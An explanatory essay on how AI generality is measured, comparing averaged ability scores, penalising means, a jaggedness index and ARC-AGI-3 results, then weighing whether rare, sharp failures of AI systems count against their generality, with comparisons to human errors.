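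Hendrycks and colleagues measure general intelligence by adding up scores for different abilities, so a point gained on one makes up for a point lost on another. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, which includes remembering today what a user explained yesterday. They acknowledge that the total can mislead, because a system with no long-term memory storage could still score 90% despite having a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside it. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which is an argument against adding the scores up.

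The weights are also open to dispute. Speed at simple tasks counts as much as reasoning, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings would be reasonable. The tests were also designed for people. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, so a short set of tests predicts much of what else a person can do. AI systems may not follow that pattern. If they don't, ten good scores are weaker evidence of breadth in a model than in a person.

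Developers can also train a model on questions close to those in the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest catching this by rewording the questions or using similar new ones. They publish scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the profile is more useful for comparing formulas than for judging the models of late 2026.

### Means that penalise imbalance

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten abilities but replaces the ordinary average with the generalised mean. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and an exponent *p*, it is

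((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The formula gives the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1, the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product) at *p* = 0, and the harmonic mean at *p* = −1. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and as *p* approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

Suppose a system scores 90 in nine abilities and 10 in the tenth. Its developer can either raise the nine strong scores to 100 or raise the weak one to 20.

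| | Before | Nine strong scores rise to 100 | Weak score rises to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 82 | 91 | 83 |
| Geometric mean | 72 | 79 | 77 |
| Harmonic mean | 50 | 53 | 67 |
| Minimum | 10 | 10 | 20 |

If a system's score is the harmonic mean of its ten ability scores, its developer should work on the weak ability, because even perfect scores in the other nine would add only three points. Under the arithmetic mean, the developer should improve the strengths instead.

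Fourati doesn't choose one exponent, and instead averages the result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. The arithmetic means are 58% and 27%. (Fourati's figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than the one in the table above.)

The range of exponents, from −1 to 1, is also a choice. Fourati uses it because stricter exponents push almost every uneven system's score to near zero, and *p* = 1 alone hides severe weaknesses. A second choice affects GPT-5's score even more. The geometric and harmonic means, which fall within this range, are zero whenever any score is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% with this substitute, 39% with 1%, and zero with no substitute. No memory test could distinguish a model with one millionth of human ability from a model with 1%, yet using 1% would raise GPT-5's final score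 from 24% to about 36%.

GPT-5's 24% on Fourati's measure comes mostly from its single zero, in memory storage. Fourati considers raising that zero to 30% and leaving the other scores unchanged. By the formula, the arithmetic mean would rise by three points, and Fourati's score would more than double, to about 55%.

Fourati justifies the heavy penalty for a missing ability by arguing that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory, so a severe weakness in one limits the whole system. That is plausible for memory but not for every ability on the list. A deaf person with perfect scores in the other nine abilities would have an arithmetic mean of 90% and a harmonic mean of zero, but nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence. How far other strengths can compensate depends on which ability is weak, and a formula with the same exponent for all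 ten can't account for that.

Fourati also points out that GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar visual puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for the lower figure, because it measures something different from ARC-AGI-2 and a match at one point in time could be a coincidence.

The method works with any set of scores, and Fourati also applies it to 17 ordinary benchmarks. A low score on one of these may only mean that the benchmark is hard. Most educated adults would score close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, so a model's low score on it would look like a gap in the model's abilities even if that score were far above the human level.

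### The jaggedness index

One way around this is to compare each score with how people do on the same task. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind use such comparisons to measure jaggedness, the unevenness of a system's abilities relative to the human pattern. For each task they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

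*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

*z* is limited to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one vastly superhuman ability can't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the *z* values across tasks. The worked example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students, and ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC puzzle tests.

| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
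|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, *z* = 1.99 | 14.25, *z* = 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% (22.8) | 41%, *z* = −1.02 | 75%, *z* = 0.47 |
| Average *z* | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two *z* values. It fell because the newer model improved much more at the puzzles than at mathematics.

An improving model could hardly have produced a different result on these tests. AIME has 15 questions, so the highest possible *z* is 2.50. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already at 1.99, which left it room to gain only 0.51 standard deviations, compared with 2.6 on ARC-AGI-1. Even a model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47, because the two maximum scores are at different distances from the human average. Morris and colleagues rightly present the example as an illustration, not as a finding about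 Gemini.

The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. People who take the AIME are unusually good at mathematics. Compared with adults in general, both Gemini models would probably reach the upper limit of 3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would be about 2.0 instead of 1.5.

A strength can't cancel a weakness in this index, since both increase the spread. But the index measures only unevenness, so a system that is equally bad at everything scores zero, as does one that is equally brilliant at everything. Morris and colleagues judge generality by the floor, the level that a system reaches across all the abilities tested. This is close to the minimum in the earlier example, where nine scores of 90 would not raise the result of a system that also scored 10.

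If a system is scored by its floor, meaning its weakest result, strengths can't offset weaknesses, but the score depends heavily on the list of tasks. Adding a task can lower the floor but never raise it. One European classification that Morris and colleagues mention has about 14,000 occupational skills, and any person tested on all of them would have a floor near zero. The approach therefore needs a short list of broad abilities, which someone has to choose. Morris and colleagues don't think the floor is all that matters, because a system that is strong in the right abilities could transform parts of society well before its floor reached human level.

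### Efficiency at learning new skills

All of these measures count skills that a system already has. The researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is better understood as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. With enough training data, a developer can make a system highly skilled at almost any fixed task. KataGo trained on far more games of Go than anyone could play in a lifetime, so its strength at Go is poor evidence that it would learn another game quickly.

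The ARC-AGI tests grew out of this idea. ARC Prize, which runs them, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the first two versions, a system sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change and must apply the same change to a new grid. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most systems scored below 20% on the first version until 2024.

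The third version, ARC-AGI-3, was released in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. At each step, an agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The agent has to work out what the cells represent, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

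The launch paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a scoring method that rewards using fewer actions. The score for each completed level is the number of actions in a human baseline divided by the number the system used, squared. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A system can therefore get a low total by using many actions as well as by failing levels.

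The scoring rules allow a little compensation between levels. A level can earn up to 115%, so a system that beats the human baseline on some levels can offset slower play on others in the same game. No game can earn more than 100%, so a surplus in one game can't make up for a deficit in another. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September even though, according to ARC Prize, it used fewer actions than the median tested person on only 96% of levels.

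### From under 1% to 100%

At the launch in March, the highest score by a leading model was 0.51%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1% (The Decoder, *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*). Eight months later, a model reached 100%. The December figures below come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

| | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
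| Best model at launch (March) | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (listed in December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (listed in December) | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup uses software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they still fit. This software added 37 points, but GPT-6 Astra was already 55 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard setup, so more of the progress since July came from the model. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, instead attributes the September result to the software.

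The right score depends on the purpose. The standard setup treats every provider alike, but the adapted one seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing a game remembers the reasoning behind the last move. The adapted setup also costs less to run, since a model that solves a game in fewer actions makes fewer requests. ARC Prize paid about $19,000 for GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapted setup and $26,000 for its 62.7% with the standard one.

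The July results are good evidence for Fourati's claim that one weakness can hold back a whole system. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem, but still scored under 8% on simple puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to lost memory. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six when its reasoning was retained. Memory may not have been the only limit, since *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores depend mainly on how well a system perceives the grid, and much less on planning. Either way, when a game requires perception, memory and planning together, a weakness in one of them lowers the score without anyone having to choose an exponent.

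The same results show that software outside the model can sometimes make up for the weakness. Zeng and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far and use it to plan. This reached 99% on the public games without any change to the models. For every game that scored below 80, that figure uses the higher of the original score and the score from a rerun with a second model. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call both kinds of help "capability contortions", their term for using strengths in one area to cover for weaknesses in another. One of their examples is a model that can't store memories and instead rereads everything in a very long prompt. Whether such help should count depends on whether the score is supposed to describe the model or the complete system that people use.

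### What a saturated test shows

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer tell them apart. The saturation of ARC-AGI-3 shows that a leading model, with its reasoning preserved, can work out the rules of an unfamiliar small game in about as few actions as a person. In March it was reasonable to doubt that language models could do this at all. The games were hidden, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

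ARC Prize's definition of general intelligence requires a model to be able to learn any skill a person can. ARC-AGI-3 covers only turn-based games on a grid, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model meets that definition. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls that model's result impressive but not proof of AGI, and considers the key question to be how robust the ability is. Users were reporting failures elsewhere within about a day of GPT-6.2 Astra's score becoming news, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

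Another reason to be careful with ARC scores is that a system built for the competition can score well without much breadth. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that runs offline on an open model and scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 36% on ARC-AGI-2. A model that small can't have nearly as much general knowledge as GPT-5, which scored 18% at best in 2025.

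The test also measures efficiency only by the number of actions a system takes in a game. It does not count the computation the system uses to decide on those actions, or what it learned before the test. A developer can train a model on thousands of similar games beforehand, and the model will then need fewer actions in a new one. Chollet's definition would count that experience against it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, warned of new forms of contamination before ARC-AGI-3 came out.

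Low scores on a new version need to be interpreted as carefully as high scores on an old one. *ARC Prize 2025* gives the design goal for every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so the designers deliberately look for weak spots. The 0.51% score in March showed that they had found one, but it didn't measure how general the models were overall. Similarly, KataGo's losses to an opponent trained to beat it didn't measure its overall strength at Go. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas, and leading models will probably do badly on it at first.

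### Failures within one ability

None of these measures reliably detects a rare failure within a single ability. Suppose a system is perfect at everything, except that it makes a disastrous error in one of every 1,000 mathematics problems. Its mathematics score is 99.9%, which lowers the arithmetic mean of ten abilities by a hundredth of a percentage point. The harmonic mean falls by about the same amount, and even the minimum is 99.9%. A formula that penalises low scores has little effect here, because averaging within mathematics has already produced a high score despite the failure.

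The jaggedness index has the same limitation, because it compares one task with another. KataGo would have a *z* of 3 for Go, the upper limit, with or without its weakness to rings of stones. ARC-AGI-3 is more sensitive to individual failures, since a single failed game lowers the total, but it has too few games to find rare ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* gives the planned size as a little over 150 games. If a system won all of them, the rule of three would imply only that it probably fails at fewer than 2% of similar games.

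The ten-ability score comes closest to measuring reliability in its memory retrieval test, part of which checks whether a model avoids stating false facts. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero on that part, but it is worth only four points in 100, and the failure it detects is common rather than rare. Fourati's appendix shows that averaging hides even this failure. GPT-5 gets 40% for memory retrieval because it recalls ideas fluently, while the geometric mean of the two parts is below 1%.

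The formulas would also work with other inputs. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of success on every task in all ten abilities. Every mean and the minimum would then be 90, making the system look perfectly balanced. If the evaluator instead entered each ability's pass^8, the chance of succeeding eight times out of eight, all of these figures would be 43. The evaluator could also enter worst-group accuracy. For failures that happen once in 1,000 tasks, though, the evaluator would still need thousands of test runs in each ability.

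## Do rare, sharp failures show that a system is not general?

Rare failures don't by themselves show that a system lacks generality, because people have them too. But if a system fails on an easy variation of a problem it has solved, its success on the original is weaker evidence of generality.

### The argument from failure

The argument has four premises:

1. A general system copes with unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones.
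2. If a system fails on a case very close to ones it handles, its successes depended on features of familiar data and not on a grasp of the task.
3. A system that depends on such features won't cope with unfamiliar cases.
4. Current AI systems fail on cases very close to ones they handle.

It follows that current AI systems are not general.

The case of Clever Hans, a horse, shows how failures can reveal what earlier successes depended on. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an account of a 2025 lecture. In Germany in 1904, Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hooves, and an official study concluded that the ability was real. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know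 the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been using a change in the questioner's expression as a cue to stop tapping.

Mitchell's group tested whether AI models reach right answers for the wrong reasons. They used ConceptARC, a simpler version of the ARC grid puzzles in which each puzzle is based on one basic idea, such as inside and outside. People and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, had to state the rule as well as draw the answer. When people drew the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. Some of the models' other rules relied on the numbers that stood for colours, which the designers meant to be arbitrary. A model's stated rule may not be what produced its answer, but Mitchell reports that the rules nearly always matched the grids.

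Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro conclude that current systems are not general. They say "artificial general intelligence" originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, and that current systems often perform worse when conditions differ only modestly from a test. They compare the systems to pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons also succeeded on new photographs, but this doesn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. They also cite a study in which language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but gave confident verdicts where people held back for lack of evidence.

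In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Mitchell argues that AI systems fail in ways people don't, so whatever internal models of the world they have "are not like ours". This is a narrower conclusion than that the systems are not general, since a general system could also have internal models unlike ours.

### The case that general intelligence allows failures

In their *Nature* comment, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks define general intelligence by breadth and depth. According to Johnson, breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. A pocket calculator lacks general intelligence because it does only one thing, however well. Neither breadth nor depth requires perfection, and people have general intelligence even though they make mistakes and nobody can do everything.

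Chen and colleagues give the same answer about hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence. They argue that people also have false memories and biases, and that this doesn't disqualify people from having general intelligence. They think the demand for perfect reliability comes from companies that want profitable products.

Duraisamy's sympathetic response, *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, repeats their warning that no individual person reaches "human level" if the phrase means matching the best expert in every field at once. Duraisamy prefers to speak of "jagged" general intelligence.

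In a reply to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that a large enough look-up table could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so we should also consider how a system produces its answers. We credit a person with intelligence partly because we know that a human brain is at work. Another philosopher, Daniel Story, objected in the same thread that the comment defines general intelligence by the cognitive tasks humans can do, then calls it human-centred bias to include tasks that need a body. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the comment for shifting between "general intelligence" and "AGI".

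Maudlin's look-up table is a good objection to inferring intelligence from behaviour, but it has little bearing on failures because the table never fails. Another commenter, Elisa Freschi, came closer to the argument from failure, writing that AI systems can make completely different types of mistakes from humans, so human error is no excuse for theirs. Researchers have tested whether human and AI errors differ, at least for images.

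### How much depends on the definition

The policy researcher Helen Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI was far from all of them, the differences between them hardly mattered. Because AI abilities are so uneven, a system can now satisfy one definition years before another. Two people can therefore agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

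Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, checked the models of early 2026 against four prominent definitions:

| Source of the definition | What a system must do |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Match the median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match people on ten mental abilities |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Be at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks |
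| OpenAI | Outperform people at most economically valuable work |

Todd concluded that the models were impressively general but met none of the four, because they had broad weaknesses in areas such as managing projects that last more than a couple of days, dealing with people who are trying to cheat them, and learning from long experience. Some of this may be out of date, since Todd wrote before GPT-6 Astra. Todd's argument didn't depend on rare, sharp failures. A system that can't do a whole kind of work lacks breadth, even if it never makes a surprising mistake elsewhere.

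Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* uses ENIAC to separate generality from reliability. ENIAC, built in 1945, was far less reliable than a modern computer, but it was already a general-purpose machine because people could program it with loops and conditions. The example shows that an unreliable machine can be general, but not that language models are. Engineers could tell from ENIAC's design that it was general, while people have to test a language model to find out how wide its range is.

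Marcus and his co-authors define generality to include robustness. On that definition, sharp failures count directly against a system's generality, even if nobody shows that the system relied on features of familiar data. But the definition needs a standard for how much robustness is enough, and the obvious one is human performance.

### People fail sharply too

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether an attack that normally fools image classifiers also fools people. They altered photographs so that ten neural networks would classify a cat as a dog, a spider as a snake, and so on. Each network first passed the image through a layer that blurred it roughly as the human eye does. Thirty-eight people viewed the pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each, then chose between two answers, such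 as cat or dog.

Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 did worse on the altered pictures than on the originals. To check whether the alterations had simply made the pictures less clear, the researchers also tested pictures with the same alterations added upside down. Of the 35 people, 22 did worse with the real alterations than with the upside-down ones, and over all the trials the difference was too large to be due to chance. In another test, people had to call a picture a cat or a dog when it showed something else, such as an aeroplane. More than half the time, they chose the animal that the alteration was meant to suggest.

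With unlimited time, people generally weren't fooled. They were also much less vulnerable than machines. The altered pictures fooled two networks 57% to 89% of the time, even though the researchers hadn't used those networks to make the pictures. But someone who mistakes a spider for a snake at a glance can still tell spiders from snakes. So a failure very close to a success doesn't always show that the success had a poor basis, contrary to the argument's second premise.

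When we compare people with machines, it is easy to overlook people's ordinary lapses. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. It points out that critics examine AI performance closely but rarely check how well people perform.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can do in principle, from performance, what it does when someone tests it. A native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". When babies drop their toys, this may reflect poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support.

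Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends the same care with machines and describes three ways to make a comparison fair.

- **Give the machine human limits.** When Elsayed and colleagues gave their networks an approximation of the human eye, the alterations needed to fool the networks began to look like dogs to people as well.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some networks label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". This seems absurd, but the networks can only choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
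- **Fit the task to each.** People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when they suddenly fail. Networks declined gradually on the same patches, which looked like a deep difference. On patches chosen for the networks, they failed suddenly too.

Some differences between humans and machines remain even in a fair comparison. Nine image networks learned to judge whether one shape was inside another, but stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Low visual acuity or a restricted list of answers can't explain this failure, so Firestone treats it as a real gap in competence. But the gap may not apply to every network of that design. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argue that feedback connections, which such networks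 lack, might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks.

A network's success after retraining is limited evidence that it was competent before. Many networks classify a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant. After training on pictures where only shape was informative, they classified such images as cats. This shows that networks of this design can learn to use shape, but the original ones had not.

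The distinction suggests a test for language models. If a model stops failing when it gets more time, a clearer format or its own earlier notes, none of which contains the answer, it probably had the ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the ARC-AGI-3 games was partly a failure of this kind, because the model did far better when the software preserved its reasoning. More time would not have helped the database analyst in *AgentSWE* that only searched for phrases from two examples. On ConceptARC, Mitchell's group found that models gave some right answers for wrong reasons. When puzzles were shown as images, models also sometimes stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid, for example because they had misjudged its size.

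### Do people and machines fail on the same things?

Two systems with the same accuracy may fail on quite different inputs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), measure this with error consistency. If two observers are right on shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the items and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

*c* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

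of them. Error consistency compares the observed share *o* with this:

κ = (*o* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Suppose two observers each get 80% of the items right. If their errors were independent, they would overlap, meaning both be right or both be wrong, on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the items. If they actually overlap on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same items.

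The researchers compared people with 16 image networks on pictures that differed from the networks' training data. On line drawings, κ averaged 0.32 between two people and 0.55 between two networks. It was close to zero between people and networks, both on line drawings and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Networks that scored better on ordinary photographs were no closer to people.

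κ can't reach 1 when two observers differ in accuracy. On black silhouettes, people averaged 75% accuracy and networks 54%. Even if a network with average accuracy got wrong every silhouette that an average person did, κ would be only 0.56. People also agree with one another only moderately, so a κ well below 1 doesn't show that a machine's errors are unlike a person's.

Newer models are more like people in this respect, but a gap remains. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for newer vision models. In *HumanVQA* (2026), where people and models answered questions about images, the best match between a model and the majority of participants was about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between a single participant and the others. These studies used different images and tasks, so they can't show how quickly the gap is closing. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade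 of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that multimodal models, which handle both text and images, made fewer errors of every type when describing scenes. The only difference that remained significant was that they sometimes relied on different parts of the image than people did.

Comparisons between language models and people have mostly concerned which tasks are difficult for each. Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that larger models still failed on questions that people find easy. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues described leading models as failing at some tasks that are simple for most people. They also cited a 2023 study of office workers, which found that the tasks AI could and couldn't do didn't match what people considered easy and difficult.

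Freschi is therefore right that the errors differ, though they differ less than they did in 2020. Chen and colleagues can reply that a general intelligence doesn't have to work like a human one. Two people with a κ of 0.32 often fail on different pictures, and that doesn't make either of them less general.

The difference matters more for how we interpret success. An examiner who sees a student solve hard algebra problems can assume the student can add, but would need to check this for an AI system. Sharp failures on easy items therefore show that we can infer less about a model than about a person from the same exam result. This conclusion is weaker than "the model is not general", but the evidence supports it much better.

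### Which properties of failures bear on generality?

At least four things about a system's failures matter to someone deciding whether to use it: how often they happen, how much damage they do, whether people can predict them, and whether every copy of the system shares them. Only their frequency is direct evidence about whether the system is general, and even that evidence depends on where the failures occur.

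If the ten tasks that system A always fails in the earlier example make up a whole kind of work, such as anything involving images, A is less general than its average suggests. System B can do all the tasks, so its weakness is unreliability rather than lack of breadth. But if B failed nine times in ten on unfamiliar tasks, it would be hard to call it competent at them.

Cost has no bearing on generality. A supervisor who has to approve large refunds limits the agent's worst error without changing its abilities.

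How predictable a system's failures are depends on the user as well as the system. An experienced user may know that a model miscounts items in photographs, while a new user would not expect it. Morris and colleagues warn that people who see a model do brilliantly at one task may overestimate its ability at other tasks and trust it too much. This risk is a reason to publish a model's weaknesses, or to keep the model away from work where nobody can check the result. Unpredictable failures matter to the question of generality only indirectly, because they make it harder to judge a system's range from a sample of tasks.

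Whether copies of a model share a failure is important for safety. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six models three times each on images of tangled paths, where the answer was a sequence of eight colours. Agreement between runs of the same model (κ) ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, although many wrong sequences were possible.

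Shared errors make a second opinion less useful. If two checkers each miss a share *e* of bad claims and their error consistency is κ, both miss

*e*² + κ*e*(1 − *e*)

of them. The table shows the result when each misses 10%. The values of κ come from image tasks, so it illustrates the effect and doesn't predict how any system would do at a refund desk.

| Pair of checkers | κ | Bad claims that both miss |
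|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 1.0% |
| Two people (line drawings) | 0.32 | 3.9% |
| Two different networks (line drawings) | 0.55 | 6.0% |
| Two runs of GPT-5.4 (tangled paths) | 0.78 | 8.0% |

An airline that uses a second copy of its agent to check the first would catch only about a fifth of the missed claims. It would do better with a person, who is more likely to make different errors from the agent's.

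None of this makes the agent less general. If a good clerk misreads a rule, a thousand identical copies would misread it too, but each would still be as generally intelligent as the original.

### When old failures disappear

Newer AI models tend to solve the problems that critics cite as failures of older ones. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* gives two examples. In January 2020, Marcus published a set of easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and two years later GPT-3 could solve most of them. He then listed 15 problems that GPT-3 couldn't solve, and within about a year GPT-4 could solve most of those.

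Mitchell answers that puzzling failures "have not gone away", but her most specific examples are old. One, from the tests on altered problems described earlier, is a maths problem about kiwis with an irrelevant remark added, and another concerns GPT-4. In the letter puzzles that she and Martha Lewis devised, people coped with a rearranged alphabet and GPT-3 and its successors did much worse, but these models are older than the systems of late 2026.

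Marcus and his co-authors also played down AI proofs of open problems, arguing that the proofs mostly recombined known techniques and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. The second point doesn't fit GPT-5.6 Sol's later proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem.

When a new model no longer fails on a published example, it may have become more capable in general, or its developers may have trained it on that example and others like it. Testing it on new examples of the same kind can show which is true. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is good evidence of a general improvement, because the games were hidden. KataGo's improvement was narrower, since its extra practice stopped known attacks but not new ones.

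Both sides accept that critics will keep finding new failures. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* expects the next update to fix particular problems but declines to bet against critics finding many others. These new failures are weak evidence against generality, because anyone who searches long enough will find failures in any imperfect system, including a person.

Measuring how hard it has become to find failures would be more informative. Researchers could search each new model with the same method and effort, and count the failures they find. Tseng and colleagues recorded something similar for Go, where nine rounds of defence meant that new attacks on KataGo took more effort and succeeded less often.
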